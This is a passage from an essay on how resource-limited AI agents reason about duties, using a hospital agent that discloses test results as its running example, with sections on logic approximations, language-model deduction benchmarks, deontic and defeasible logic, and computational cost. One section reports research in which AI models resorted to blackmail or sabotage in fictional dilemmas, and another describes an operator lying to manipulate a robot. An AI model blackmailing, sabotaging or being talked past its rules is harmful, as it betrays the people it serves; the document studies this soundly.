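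Some evidence suggests that reasoning by default can save time without lowering performance. *Almost Ideal* (Dantas, 2016) compared two programs in a game in which an explorer searches a dark cave for gold. The cave is a grid with pits and a monster called the Wumpus, and the explorer senses a breeze in squares next to a pit and a stench in squares next to the Wumpus. One program calculated probabilities, and the other formed defeasible beliefs, which it withdrew when it found contrary evidence. Dantas ran 1,000 trials for each cave size from 2 to 10. Both programs averaged about two-thirds of the maximum score, but as the caves grew, the time needed rose exponentially for the probabilistic program and only polynomially for the other. With nine unexplored squares whose contents depended on one another, the probabilistic program needed a table of 512 rows, and each further square would double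 it. However, that program calculated exact probabilities, which can often be estimated with less computation by sampling.

### Running a sound test and a complete test together

An agent can also use unsound inference safely if it relies only on the negative answers. In 1995 Marco Schaerf and Marco Cadoli proposed a pair of approximations to classical logic, one sound but incomplete and the other complete but unsound. Finger and Wassermann (2006) describe both briefly in *Logics for Approximate Reasoning*. The agent's designers write its beliefs as clauses and choose a set S of statements that seem relevant to the question.

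- The sound test discards every clause that mentions a statement outside S. The remaining clauses are among the agent's beliefs, so whatever follows from them follows from its beliefs.
- The complete test keeps every clause but deletes the parts that mention statements outside S. Removing an alternative from an "or" makes it stronger, so whatever follows from the original beliefs also follows from the shortened ones. If a conclusion fails even this test, it does not follow.

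Suppose someone telephones for Ms Berg's result, and the agent believes:

1. The caller treats Ms Berg.
2. The caller does not treat Ms Berg, or the caller may be told.
3. The result is not ready, or the laboratory has signed it.

The designers put every statement into S except "the laboratory has signed it". The sound test then discards belief 3, and the complete test shortens it to "the result is not ready".

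| Possible conclusion | Sound test | Complete test | What the agent can rely on |
|---|---|---|---|
| The caller may be told | follows | follows | It follows |
| The result is ready | does not follow | does not follow | It does not follow |
| The result is not ready | does not follow | follows | Nothing yet |

The true set of consequences always lies between the sets that the two tests accept. Where the tests disagree, the agent can enlarge S and try again. With the laboratory's signature in S, both tests show that "the result is not ready" does not follow from the beliefs. The complete test's earlier answer of "follows" was wrong, but it did no harm because the agent never acts on that answer from the complete test alone.

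The worst-case running time grows in proportion to the size of the beliefs but doubles with each statement added to S, so the method works best when S is small. In Schaerf and Cadoli's example, an agent must find out whether cows have molar teeth from eight clauses about animals. Three statements in S, along with those in the question, are enough for the sound test to answer yes using only four of the clauses. When S is empty, the sound test reduces to Levesque's logic of explicit belief. Cadoli and Schaerf also applied the technique to default logic.

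Finger and Wassermann criticise the original method for giving no strategy for choosing S. The complete test also can't reject anything if a clause lies wholly outside S, because it deletes everything in that clause and leaves an empty clause, from which everything follows. S must therefore contain something from every clause, including clauses about other patients. For a database of 4,000 patients, the sound test is much more practical.

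### How errors build up

A small error rate at each step can become a large one over a long chain. If each step is right with probability p, and errors are independent, then all n steps are right with probability pⁿ. At 99 per cent a step, a 10-step chain is right about 90 per cent of the time, and a 100-step chain about 37 per cent. For 100-step chains to be right 99 per cent of the time, each step must be right 99.99 per cent of the time.

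Errors are often not independent. An agent that has misread a rule will get every step that uses the rule wrong, so its errors cluster in the chains that use that rule. Suppose 1 per cent of all steps are wrong. If the errors all fall in one chain out of every hundred, 99 per cent of chains are right, whatever their length. If they are spread as widely as possible, 90 per cent of 10-step chains are right, but every 100-step chain contains an error. So a designer who knows only the average error rate can estimate roughly how many short chains will be right, but can infer very little about long ones.

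A chain with a wrong step can still end in a true conclusion, especially if the question is yes or no. Repeating the work is the usual remedy for errors, but it helps less when the errors have a common cause. If an agent is right 90 per cent of the time, a majority vote over three independent runs is right about 97 per cent of the time. But if all three runs misread the same handover note in the same way, the vote is no better than a single run.

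### Long deductions by language models

Many agents now reason with a language model, a program that generates text piece by piece according to probabilities learned in training. The model can write "therefore" before a sentence that does not follow, and it can miss conclusions that do. Its reasoning in words is thus not guaranteed to be sound or complete, and designers can only measure how close it comes.

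In *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog*, Al-Negheimish, Ilieva and Kim (2026) tested eight models on 2,400 problems. In each problem, the model must determine whether a statement can be proved from a list of facts and simple if-then rules. Half the statements are provable, so guessing scores 50 per cent. The longest path through the proof has up to 22 steps, but the proof also uses all the remaining rules and facts in the list, so the total number of steps is far larger.

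All the models did well on shallow problems, but most were near chance beyond depth 10. The best, GPT-5.5, stayed accurate up to depth 16 and fell to 67 per cent at depth 20. Claude Opus 4.7 did about as well as GPT-5.5 up to depth 12 but was near chance at depth 22. The researchers capped the length of the models' output, and a higher limit might have raised the scores. A standard Prolog interpreter solved even the largest problems in half a second, so an agent that can call one has no reason to solve them in words.

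Deeper problems were also longer, so the researchers ran a second experiment, on four open models, that kept length constant. Average accuracy still fell, from 85.5 per cent at depth 0 to 68 per cent at depth 10. *Certify What You Plant* (2026) reports a similar effect on problems with fewer than 15 premises, where accuracy fell from 58 per cent when the proof needed at most 7 steps to 17 per cent when it needed 13 or more.

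Most of the models' errors were the less dangerous kind. As the problems grew, several models increasingly answered "unprovable" whether or not this was true. At depth 22, DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrongly rejected 97 of the 100 provable statements but correctly rejected 91 of the 100 unprovable ones. A hospital agent with this bias would refuse most callers if it released results only to those it could prove were entitled to them. If it instead released results unless it could prove that the caller worked for an insurer, the same bias would be disastrous, because the agent would release them to most insurers' employees who called.

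### Negation and rewording

A sound and complete reasoner gives equivalent questions the same answer. Gu and Chen (2026), in *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, wrote 350 logic questions and reworded each in four ways. For example, they turned "if it is raining, then the ground is wet" into "if the ground is not wet, then it is not raining". GPT-5.4-mini answered 98.9 per cent of the original questions correctly, but it answered all five versions correctly for only 60.3 per cent of them. GPT-5.4 was equally accurate on the originals and answered all five versions correctly 86.6 per cent of the time. The older o4-mini, which OpenAI built for reasoning, did so 96.9 per cent of the time. Putting a question into the passive voice rarely caused errors, so the models were sensitive mainly to changes in logical form.

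More reasoning did not always help. At a higher reasoning-effort setting, GPT-5.4-mini's score rose to 85.4 per cent, but GPT-5.4's stayed at 86.6. GPT-5.4 improved from 50 to 94 per cent on nested negations but fell from 92 to 20 per cent on the 250 questions with "all" and "some", wrongly answering "Cannot be determined" to 119 of them.

Adding "not" to a question can lead a language model to answer it wrongly. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) asked models questions such as "What is the capital of Spain?" with and without an added "not". Where a model had answered the original question correctly, it often gave the same answer to the negated one, naming Madrid as a city that is not the capital of Spain. GPT-5.6 Luna did this in about 52 per cent of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in about 40 per cent. These are strange questions, and a person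 might also take the "not" for a slip. But the hospital's duties include a prohibition, and an agent asked who must not get Ms Berg's result should not name her doctor.

Models can also be inconsistent in their degrees of confidence. *Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?* (2026) compares how strongly models judge a claim to be true with how strongly they judge it to be false. When given the evidence, Qwen and Llama models gave inconsistent answers in about a quarter of 288 pairs.

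### Steps that a model rejects when asked again

Someone who asserts that one sentence follows from another should still accept the inference when asked about it separately. Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026), in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, tested whether models do this. They gave 24 models 300 problems in propositional logic and asked for full proofs. A model could draw each conclusion from at most five earlier sentences, and a program checked every step. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote correct proofs for 72 per cent of the problems, GPT-5.2 for 53 per cent, Claude Opus 4.5 for 44 per cent and GPT-4o, from 2024, for 1 per cent.

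Many of the mistakes were elementary. In one proof, GPT-5.2 inferred A₁₅ from "A₁₆ or A₁₅". The researchers took one bad step from each logically faulty proof by the nine best models and asked the model that had written it whether the conclusion followed. The models rejected every step, gave counterexamples and rated the questions as easy.

A model that rejected everything would also get a perfect score on this test, and the models tended to find faults that weren't there when checking whole proofs. But Gemini 3.1 judged 96 per cent of 300 proofs correctly and never accepted a faulty one, so it was not rejecting proofs indiscriminately. Like Cherniak's Smith with his match, the models can make the right judgement but don't reliably do so in the middle of a longer task. A designer can therefore ask the model about each step again as a separate question, although the second answer isn't guaranteed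 to be right either.

The study also shows that such errors are far from independent. Gemini 3.1 made an estimated 1,046 logical errors, about 25 in every thousand lines. All of them fell in 61 of the 300 proofs, so about 80 per cent of the proofs had none. These figures imply an average of about 138 lines per proof, and if the errors had been independent, only about 3 per cent of proofs of that length would have been free of them. The model did very well on some families of problems and badly on others, such as those that require counting. A hospital therefore needs a separate error rate for each kind of inference its agent makes.

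### Whether language models pass the minimum test

Current models easily meet Cherniak's minimal condition, since they make many useful inferences. The hospital's test is stricter, because the agent must always make the five inferences on the list.

On short lists of facts and rules, the four open models that Al-Negheimish and colleagues studied most closely averaged 99 per cent accuracy at depth 2 and 98 per cent at depth 4, so they were usually but not always right. Longer lists lowered accuracy even when there was almost nothing to infer. At depth 0, where the model only has to find a fact in the list, average accuracy fell from 99 per cent with about 130 tokens (words or parts of words) to 85.5 per cent with about 2,600. One of the four was a small model, which probably lowered the average, and stronger models would do better. Still, the hospital should test its agent on full patient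 files, and should include reworded and negated versions of the questions.

No number of successes proves that the agent will never fail. If it passes 300 independent trials without a mistake, the testers can be 95 per cent confident that its failure rate is below 1 per cent, because an agent that failed 1 per cent of the time would pass all 300 only about one time in twenty. Lowering that limit to 0.1 per cent takes about 3,000 trials. The testers must repeat the trials when the supplier changes the model. With an agent that applies explicit rules, they can establish its reliability by inspecting the rules and the program that applies them.

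### Whether the written reasoning produces the answer

A model's written reasoning may not show how it reached its answer, even when it looks like a proof. Al-Negheimish and colleagues examined 84 answers in which GPT-5.5 had correctly called a statement at depth 22 unprovable. Only 34 identified the missing fact, while 21 wrongly cited provable facts as missing, 15 were vague, and 14 gave no explanation. The explanations were summaries, because OpenAI keeps the model's full reasoning private. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, whose full reasoning is public, identified the missing fact in only 11 per cent of its correct rejections.

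This shows that a right answer can come with wrong reasoning, but the reasoning may still have affected the answer. For example, a model may answer "unprovable" because it has just written, wrongly, that some fact is missing. To find out, researchers have to change something and see whether the answer changes. Gu and Chen's experiment was a crude test of this. A higher reasoning setting changed many of the answers, so the reasoning does influence them. But even reasoning that affects an answer can leave out what decided it. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models sample questions whose right answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, and their explanations almost never mentioned the pattern.

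This matters less for checking a conclusion than for predicting the agent's behavior. If a separate program confirms that the written steps form a valid proof from true records, the conclusion is true however the model arrived at it. To predict what the agent will do with the next caller, though, the hospital needs to know what drives its answers, and the written steps are weak evidence of that.

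### When an unsound step is tolerable

A designer can accept an unsound step if the agent can withdraw the conclusion before it does harm. The hospital agent may assume that this week's doctor is the same as last week's while it drafts a message, as long as it checks the rota before sending the message. The agent must withdraw a wrong conclusion before the first action that nobody can undo, such as disclosing a medical result.

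Where withdrawal is impossible, the hospital may still accept the step if it knows the error rate and can tolerate it. Suppose a language model reads handover notes to determine who is covering for whom, and the hospital sends 200 results a day based on its readings. At an error rate of 1 per cent, two results a day go to the wrong doctor, and at 0.1 per cent, one does every five days. The hospital might tolerate the lower rate if every possible recipient is a doctor on the same ward, but not if some work for insurers. It has to measure the rate on its own notes, since a supplier's benchmark may contain nothing like them.

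The remaining option is to have a separate, sound program check the language model's output. The model can then reach a conclusion by any method, but the agent acts only if the program can derive that conclusion from the records or confirm that the proposed action breaks no rule. The agent should require this check when a caller may work for Ms Berg's insurer, because the agent can't take back what it has told the caller, and someone who keeps calling may succeed even if the error rate is low.

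## Writing moral beliefs that a limited reasoner can act on

A program can confirm that an action breaks no rule only if somebody has written the rules in a form it can apply, and it can't apply "respect patients' privacy" as written. The hospital has to turn its duties into sentences that a limited reasoner can use to decide what to do about the next caller. Small differences in how the designers write these sentences can matter more than the choice of logic.

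### From a stored duty to a sent message

In *SophoLab*, Wiegel worked out how a duty gets from a database into an action. As before, Bᵢ stands for what agent i believes, O for what ought to be and STIT for "sees to it that". Something is forbidden if its opposite is obligatory, and permitted if it is not forbidden. In 2009 Wiegel and Jan van den Berg applied the design to a hospital agent. With r for Ms Berg's result, one can write the two duties of her hospital's agent as follows:

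Bᵢ(Dr Adams treats Ms Berg) → O([i STIT Dr Adams knows r])

O(¬[i STIT the insurer knows r])

In words, if the agent believes that Dr Adams treats Ms Berg, it ought to see to it that he knows her result and ought not to see to it that the insurer knows it. The position of "not" in the second formula matters because O([i STIT ¬(the insurer knows r)]) would oblige the agent to keep the result from the insurer by any available means, such as blocking a clerk's email. The hospital probably doesn't want a data agent to do that.

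A further formula leads from duty to action:

Bᵢ(O(φ)) → Dᵢ(φ) → Iᵢ(φ)

If the agent believes that φ is obligatory, it desires φ, and if it desires φ, it intends φ. In JACK, the arrows stand for one thing triggering another:

1. The agent stores the duty as a row in a table. The row has a name, a "sphere" in which the duty applies (medical care, say, but not insurance), the duty itself and a mark for true or false.
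2. Ms Berg's result arrives and changes the agent's beliefs. The change triggers an event, which plays the part of a desire.
3. The agent looks for plans that can respond to the event. Each plan has a context check, a logical expression with blanks that the program tries to fill from its tables. For the sending plan it might be "x treats Ms Berg, and no rule forbids telling x". The program makes one copy of the plan for each way of filling the blanks, so there is a copy for Dr Adams and none for the insurer.
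4. If several plans pass, the agent chooses between them by a fixed ranking or by running another plan that compares them.
5. The agent commits itself to the chosen plan, which is its intention, and carries it out.

The program finds and matches rows, which takes little more than the unit propagation of belief level 0 and requires no proof in modal logic at any step.

The design is weak at step 4 because the program represents a duty as just another plan. Wiegel remarks that feeding someone poor and blowing one's nose are both sequences of actions, and that only the ranking and reasoning attached to them make one of them an obligation. If a programmer ranks "save network traffic" above "inform the doctor", the agent will hold the right moral belief but never act on it.

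### Whether the duty depends on the belief

The first formula above says that if the agent believes something, it ought to act. A designer could easily write something slightly different, that it ought to be the case that if the agent believes it, it acts. With p for "Dr Adams treats Ms Berg" and q for "Dr Adams knows r", the two are:

(1) Bᵢ(p) → O([i STIT q])

(2) O(Bᵢ(p) → [i STIT q])

Suppose the agent believes p. Modus ponens then gives a duty to inform Dr Adams from (1), but not from (2), because the "if" in (2) is inside the obligation. Rule (2) forbids believing p without informing him, so the agent could comply with the rule by deleting the belief, for example by clearing the ward's entries from its memory.

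An agent can act on (1) directly, so (1) is the better form to store. But an agent that never opens the rota never acquires the belief, and so never acquires the duty. The hospital must therefore give the agent a separate duty to consult the rota. It may also want a third version, p → O([i STIT q]), in which the duty depends on who actually treats Ms Berg. The agent can apply this version only through its beliefs, but inspectors can use it to judge the outcome.

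The two standards can conflict even when no one reasons badly. Ramírez Abarca and Broersen (2021), in *A Deontic Stit Logic Based on Beliefs and Expected Utility*, use an example from the film *The Verdict*. An anaesthetist has a chart that wrongly lists the patient as not having eaten. She gives the anaesthetic, and the patient dies. In their model, anaesthetising a patient with an empty stomach has a value of 1, anaesthetising one who has eaten has a value of −1, and withholding the anaesthetic has a value of 0. She thinks the patient is nine times as likely to have an empty stomach as to have eaten, so the expected value of giving the anaesthetic is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8, which is better than the 0 for withholding it.

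Ramírez Abarca and Broersen's logic then gives three different verdicts on what she ought to do at that moment. Objectively, she ought to withhold the anaesthetic. Based on what she knows for certain, she has no duty either way, because each option is better in one of the cases she can't rule out. Based on her beliefs, she ought to give it, and they offer this as a reason to excuse her.

The values are only illustrative, but what she ought to do depends on them. If a death counted as −10, the expected value would be −0.1, and she ought to withhold the anaesthetic even though she still thinks the chart is probably right. A hospital that wants its agent to reason this way has to assign a numerical value to wrongly disclosing a result.

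### What the agent does when the rules are silent

Ms Berg goes home and collapses. A paramedic calls the hospital from her living room and asks for her last potassium result. The hospital's rules mention doctors, ward nurses, insurers and employers, but nobody thought to include paramedics.

What happens next depends on how the agent treats missing entries, and JACK offers two kinds of table for this. A closed-world table stores only what is true and counts everything else as false. An open-world table stores both true and false entries and counts everything else as unknown. Wiegel chose open-world tables for moral beliefs, partly because in a closed-world table "everything the modeller forgot to specify as morally good" would count as wrong.

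That is correct for a table of permitted acts. If the table lists prohibitions, the same closed-world reading makes everything that the modeller forgot permissible. So a closed world is neither strict nor lenient until one knows what the table lists:

| What the tables list | What silence means | The paramedic | A journalist who calls next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibitions | Allowed | Gets the result | Gets the result |
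| Permissions | Forbidden | Gets nothing | Gets nothing |
| Both | Unknown | Waits for a person to decide | Waits for a person to decide |

The first row fails with the journalist and the second with the paramedic. The third most accurately reflects what the hospital has decided, but it helps only if someone is available to answer, and the agent still needs a rule for what to do in the meantime.

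An open-world table can also behave like the first row by accident. If a plan's context check is "the table does not list telling x as forbidden", the check passes when the answer is unknown. The check has to be "the table lists telling x as permitted", with a separate plan for unknown cases.

The same problem arises in the logic, which defines "permitted" as "not forbidden". Wiegel was uneasy about this and asked whether shooting someone would be permissible if the agent merely lacked a plan not to shoot. Georg Henrik von Wright, who founded modern deontic logic in 1951, later distinguished weak permission, which is only the absence of a prohibition, from strong permission, which some rule grants. The hospital should require strong permission for disclosing medical results, and after this call it should add a rule that grants it to paramedics.

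A missing rule is less dangerous when it concerns a positive duty. If no rule obliges the agent to tell the hospital's gardener about the result, the agent can safely conclude that it has no duty to do so. The designers can therefore use a closed-world table for what the agent must do and an open-world table for what it may do.

### What a sound inference about duties preserves

Soundness is defined in terms of truth, but duties may be neither true nor false. "Give doctors their patients' results" is a command, and commands are neither true nor false. Yet "Give Dr Adams Ms Berg's result" seems to follow logically from that command and "Dr Adams treats Ms Berg". Either such inferences are not logical, or logic is about more than truth. The Danish philosopher Jørgen Jørgensen raised this problem in the 1930s.

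One reply is to reason about the rules instead of issuing them. "The hospital's rules require the agent to inform Dr Adams" is true or false even if commands are neither. Input/output logic, which David Makinson and Leendert van der Torre introduced in 2000, instead treats each norm as a pair of a condition and a requirement. The pair has no truth value, but the logic determines which requirements follow from a given set of facts.

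On either reply, a hospital can ask for an agent that reasons soundly about its duties, meaning that it derives only those that the rules impose, given what its records contain. No proof system can settle whether the rules are morally right, just as soundness did not protect the agent from a database that named the wrong doctor. Someone who thinks that moral statements are objectively true can accept this too, since a sound reasoner can still reach false conclusions from false moral premises.

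This leaves open when a set of rules imposes a duty that it doesn't state, and the best-known logic of duty derives far too many such duties.

### Duties that nobody wanted

In standard deontic logic, φ is obligatory if it is true in every ideal world, meaning every possible world in which all duties are fulfilled. This definition has the same form as Hintikka's definition of belief and the same effect, which is that whatever follows from an obligation is also obligatory.

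The Danish legal philosopher Alf Ross pointed out in 1941 that this implies that if someone ought to post a letter, they ought to post it or burn it. The hospital agent ought to send the result to Dr Adams, so by the same reasoning it ought to send it to Dr Adams or pin it to the ward noticeboard.

A defender of the logic can reply that the original duty remains in force, so an agent that uses the noticeboard fulfils the weaker duty but violates the stronger one and has no excuse. This reply is fair for a reasoner who considers all its duties together. But a BDI agent handles goals one at a time and looks for any plan that achieves the current one. If it has derived "Dr Adams or the noticeboard" as a goal, it can achieve that goal with the noticeboard plan.

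Other derived duties are worse. Suppose somebody leaks Ms Berg's result and the agent ought to report the leak. Nobody can report a leak that hasn't happened, so "the agent reports the leak" entails "there was a leak". By the same principle, there ought to have been a leak.

The real damage comes when duties conflict. Suppose Dr Adams treats Ms Berg but also assesses claims for her insurer two days a week. The rule about doctors and the rule about insurers now both apply to him. Standard deontic logic assumes that nothing is both obligatory and forbidden, so the rules and the facts contradict each other and everything follows. Dropping that assumption doesn't help much:

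1. The agent ought to tell Dr Adams.
2. The agent ought not to tell Dr Adams.
3. So it ought both to tell him and not to tell him. (The logic joins separate duties into one.)
4. So it ought to publish the result in the newspaper. (Anything follows from a contradiction, and whatever follows from a duty is a duty.)

A complete reasoner could derive the fourth line. An agent too limited to get past the second would be much better off, because it could report the conflict and stop.

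I think the fault lies in the definition of obligation, and that a complete system for a better deontic logic would do no harm. So "complete" is not a meaningful requirement for moral reasoning until someone has said which logic of duty the agent should be complete for, and there is no agreement on that.

The logic of Ramírez Abarca and Broersen is sound, complete and decidable, but it also obliges an agent to see to every consequence of its duties. The agent must even see to whatever is already settled, such as that it either rains or doesn't. This is tolerable in an external logic. They intend it for testing the behavior of AI systems, and a tester who asks about one duty at a time never has to deal with the pointless ones. It would be a poor choice for a program that searches for things it ought to do.

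The hospital agent can avoid the problem by treating "the agent must tell Dr Adams" as a single statement with no internal structure. Its logic can still derive "the agent must tell Dr Adams, or it must pin up the result", but this means that it has at least one of the two duties, not that it has one duty it can meet by doing either. If the designers add a rule that the agent never both must and must not tell the same person, the conflict over Dr Adams produces an empty clause, and the check for empty clauses reports it. The agent can then reason completely about facts while drawing almost no inferences from the content of its duties.

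### Rules that other rules can defeat

Reporting every conflict will annoy the staff if the hospital already knows how it wants most of them resolved. Defeasible logic, which Donald Nute developed in the 1980s, was built for this. It has strict rules without exceptions, defeasible rules that other rules can override, and a ranking that settles which of two conflicting rules wins. (It also has "defeaters", which can block a conclusion but never establish one.) The hospital might write:

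- Rule A: if x treats y, the agent must tell x about y's result.
- Rule B: if x works for y's insurer, the agent must not tell x about y's result.
- Rule C: if x works for y's insurer but is on ward duty today, rule B's prohibition does not apply to x.

To accept a conclusion, the agent needs a rule for it whose conditions all hold. For every rule supporting the opposite conclusion, the agent must also find either a condition it can't establish or a higher-ranked rule that beats the opposing one. When Dr Adams is on the ward, the agent informs him because the designers ranked C above B. When he is at the insurer's office, A and B both apply. If neither ranks higher, the agent accepts neither conclusion.

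<br>

In that last outcome, the agent has failed to derive a prohibition, so an agent that allows whatever it can't show to be forbidden would tell him. Unless the agent records that two rules cancelled each other out, it can't distinguish this case from one in which no rule applied.

Michael Maher proved in 2001 that a program can compute every conclusion of a propositional defeasible theory in time proportional to the theory's size. Roughly, once the program settles a condition, it crosses that condition off the rules that mention it and never revisits it. Guido Governatori and colleagues later showed that conclusions can also be computed in linear time when the theory includes obligations and several kinds of permission. By comparison, a complete classical reasoner may need exponential time.

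The agent is fast but misses some conclusions. Because it never splits cases, if it knows only that the caller is either the doctor or the ward nurse, it can't conclude that the caller may be told, though an agent at belief level 1 could. The result also applies only to rules about particular individuals. With 4,000 patients and 500 staff, rule A alone has two million instances, so the program should fill in only the ones that concern the current call.

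### Learning the rules from a judge

Somebody still has to think of the rules and rank them. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (Dargasz, 2025) describes an agent that learns them from criticism. The agent delivers packages across a narrow bridge in a simulated world. If it collides with people on the bridge, it may push them into the river, and people in the river drown unless it rescues them.

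The agent reasons with defeasible rules like those developed by the philosopher John Horty. One rule makes "somebody is in the water" a reason to attempt a rescue, and another makes "somebody is on the bridge" a reason not to push. The agent starts without these rules, so it walks past a drowning person and delivers its package. A moral judge then tells it that it had a reason to attempt a rescue, and it adds that rule. If two duties conflict, the judge's feedback can also teach it which to put first. In the experiments, a simple rule-based program played the judge.

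Here the agent receives the reason it shouldn't let someone drown, and the designers can read the resulting rule. Ordinary reinforcement learning would give the agent a low score and leave it to work out why. A filter can enforce the duty not to push anybody off the bridge by removing any move that would do so, but the agent has to learn a whole sequence of moves to fulfill the duty to rescue someone.

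Dargasz says that an agent which learns to do this reasons soundly, and explains in a footnote that "soundly" is not meant in its technical sense but means that the agent's decisions rest on valid moral reasons. In the example, an agent ranks rescue above not pushing, so it pushes one person off the bridge to save another from drowning. Many people would call that wrong, but the agent's inference is unobjectionable given its ranking, so their disagreement is with the judge who taught it the ranking. Dargasz also discusses the objection that the framework neglects consequences and their probabilities.

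This kind of learning would suit the hospital during testing, when the privacy officer could play callers the rules don't mention and explain each of the agent's mistakes. Once the agent was in service, it would first learn about employers by giving one a patient's private information.

### Recognising that an act falls under a rule

All these methods assume that the agent can tell when a rule's conditions hold. Wiegel found this much harder than the logic. The agent must recognize, for example, that hitting someone counts as hurting a fellow human being and that scratching its ear is morally irrelevant.

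Prohibitions were especially awkward to write. Wiegel first considered storing "do not kill" as a plan that takes precedence over other plans, but not killing isn't a specific plan, since an agent does it by drinking coffee or doing anything else harmless. Killing isn't a single act that can be forbidden either, because it includes shooting, strangling and indefinitely many other acts with the same outcome. So the rule has to name a state that the agent must not bring about, and the context check of every plan has to compare the plan's likely results with a list of such states. This works only as well as the agent can predict the results of its plans.

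Incomplete knowledge therefore undermines prohibitions more than positive duties, as Wiegel saw. If the agent doesn't realise that it could page Dr Adams, it can still email him. But if it fails to recognise one way of disclosing a result to the insurer, it may disclose the result that way, even if it recognises all the others. For example, it might refuse to read out the result but confirm to the insurer that Ms Berg has an appointment at the dialysis unit.

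In *Machine Ethics, the Frame Problem, and Theory of Mind*, Briggs gives the example of a robot whose only ethical rule is that it must not knock down a tower of soda cans that doesn't belong to its operator. The robot refuses an order to knock down the red tower, which belongs to someone else. But if it is told to turn until it faces the tower and then go straight, it drives into the cans, because no one has told it that driving into a tower will knock the tower over.

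A complete logic would not have saved the tower, because "Going straight will break the rule" does not follow from the robot's premises. The programmers can add the missing premise, but then they need others for a tower hidden behind another one, or one that falls sideways into its neighbour. If they add every premise needed, the robot has too many consequences to work through before it can move. This is a form of the frame problem, the difficulty of working out which consequences of an action are relevant without examining all of them.

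Briggs then lets the operator lie. A robot that trusts people believes the operator's claim that its sensor is broken and the red tower is really green. A version that trusts its own sensors over the operator still believes the claim that the owner has given the tower away. A third version stops believing anyone who has once given an unethical order, so it becomes useless when an honest user mixes up two towers and can't get it to believe that this was a mistake. The hospital agent must likewise decide whether to believe a caller who says, "I've taken over from Dr Adams."

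For the near future, Wiegel proposed that designers classify everything in advance. The agent's tables would list each act's type, the person it affects, its consequences and how that person would regard them. This is practical for a hospital agent that can send only a dozen kinds of message, but unworkable for one that converses freely, because it can word the same disclosure in any number of ways.

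A current language model easily recognises that hitting someone hurts them, or that an appointment at a dialysis unit reveals something about a patient's kidneys. It does this without any list of types, but also without a guarantee that it will be right. Wiegel's 2007 view that neural networks could learn to recognise morally relevant acts, but only with "very modest" results, is therefore out of date.

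### Moral training without stored duties

If a language model can recognise such cases, perhaps it can also learn to act well without reasoning from a table of duties. The best evidence I know of comes from Anthropic, whose researchers had found that AI models sometimes resorted to blackmail or sabotage in fictional dilemmas. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried several ways of training this behaviour out of Claude Sonnet 4.

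They first trained the model on about 10,000 examples that closely resembled the test and in which the model declined to do the wrong thing. This reduced the rate of misconduct only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the responses also discussed the ethical reasons for declining, the rate fell to about 3 per cent, and with nearly three times as much data it fell to about 1 per cent. A different set of examples, in which a user faced the dilemma and the model only gave advice, did equally well with one twenty-eighth as much data as the larger set.

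The last result is the most striking because the training contained no cases in which the model itself had to act. It suggests that the model learned something more general than "don't blackmail engineers". The better examples also differed from the others in overall quality, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of giving reasons. Most of the effect of the advice data came from having a model rewrite each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, its statement of how Claude should behave. Without that step, the rate was 19 per cent.

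So an agent can behave much better without anyone writing down a duty for it to reason from. But these failure rates come from a particular test and can mislead. Kutasov and colleagues found that training on cases like the test improved the test score without improving results on separate audits of the model's behavior. Before the new training, Sonnet 4 also misbehaved more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. A different name would not affect an agent that derived its conduct from a stored duty.

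A model can also learn different rules from the same examples of good conduct. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents that discussed a specification of their intended behavior, then trained them all on the same examples of good conduct. The models could still end up with different values, depending on which specification the documents had discussed. If a hospital trains its agent on a thousand polite refusals to insurers, it can't be sure whether the agent has learned to refuse insurers or to refuse people who mention money.

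Training can also fix the tested behavior but leave much other misbehavior in place. Anthropic trained a released model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, on cases like the test, and its blackmail rate on the test fell almost to zero. Kutasov and colleagues found that in situations very different from that training, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not been trained on such cases. The success with advice shows that this isn't inevitable, but a hospital can't know in advance which kind of training its system has had.

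The agent can still use such a model to read the request and work out what the caller would learn from each possible answer, which Wiegel's tables could not do. A short list of ranked rules can then decide whether the caller may learn it. Briggs's dishonest operator would attack the model, so the agent should take the caller's identity from the staff list and a call back to a known number, never from the model's reading of what the caller says.

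## Deciding what the agent does when it runs out of time

An agent that reads requests with a language model and then applies ranked rules may still be working when somebody needs its answer. Suppose that late in the evening Ms Berg's blood test shows a dangerous potassium level, and the agent hasn't yet worked out whether Dr Adams or Dr Chen is treating her. Its designers have to decide beforehand how long it may reason and what it does when the time is up.

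### How much computation moral theories demand

In *On the computational complexity of ethics* (2024), the philosopher Jakob Stenseke tried to measure how much computation morality requires. For each of the main moral theories, he specified what an agent starts with and what it must produce, then asked how fast the number of steps grows with the size of the problem in the worst case. He mostly required the best answer, because accepting a nearly best one would mean having to justify how far from the best is acceptable.

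Consequentialism judges actions by their outcomes, so the agent has to find the action with the best outcome. Stenseke first gives the agent an oracle, an imaginary device that returns the moral value of any outcome in one step. An agent that must choose one of n actions asks the oracle n questions. If it can combine actions, and a combination may be better or worse than the sum of its parts, it has to ask about every set of actions, which takes 2ⁿ − 1 questions. If the order of the actions matters too, the number grows roughly like n factorial. Four actions give 15 sets and 64 ordered plans, and ten give 1,023 sets and nearly ten million ordered plans.

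This result doesn't rest on any unproved conjecture, since an agent that skips one combination can't rule out that it was the best. But it assumes that values can combine in any way. If the value of a combination is just the sum of its actions' values, the agent can perform every action with a positive value, and n questions are enough. Most of the hospital agent's choices are like this, because informing Ms Berg's doctor has little effect on whether it should inform another patient's doctor.

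Deontology judges actions by rules or duties. An agent that has stored the right action for every situation needs only one look-up, however many situations there are. This assumes that the agent can recognise the situation and that somebody has filled in an enormous table. The problem is much harder if the agent must find rules that everyone would benefit from following. Stenseke treats this as a problem in game theory. An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player can gain by being the only one to change strategy. Every finite game has an equilibrium, but deciding whether a game has an equilibrium that gives each player at least a specified payoff is NP-complete, even if the agent knows every player's options and preferences.

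A program can find some equilibria in polynomial time if the players can all act on a common signal, such as a traffic light. A hospital staff rota works similarly. It assigns patients to each doctor, so no one has to predict what the others will do.

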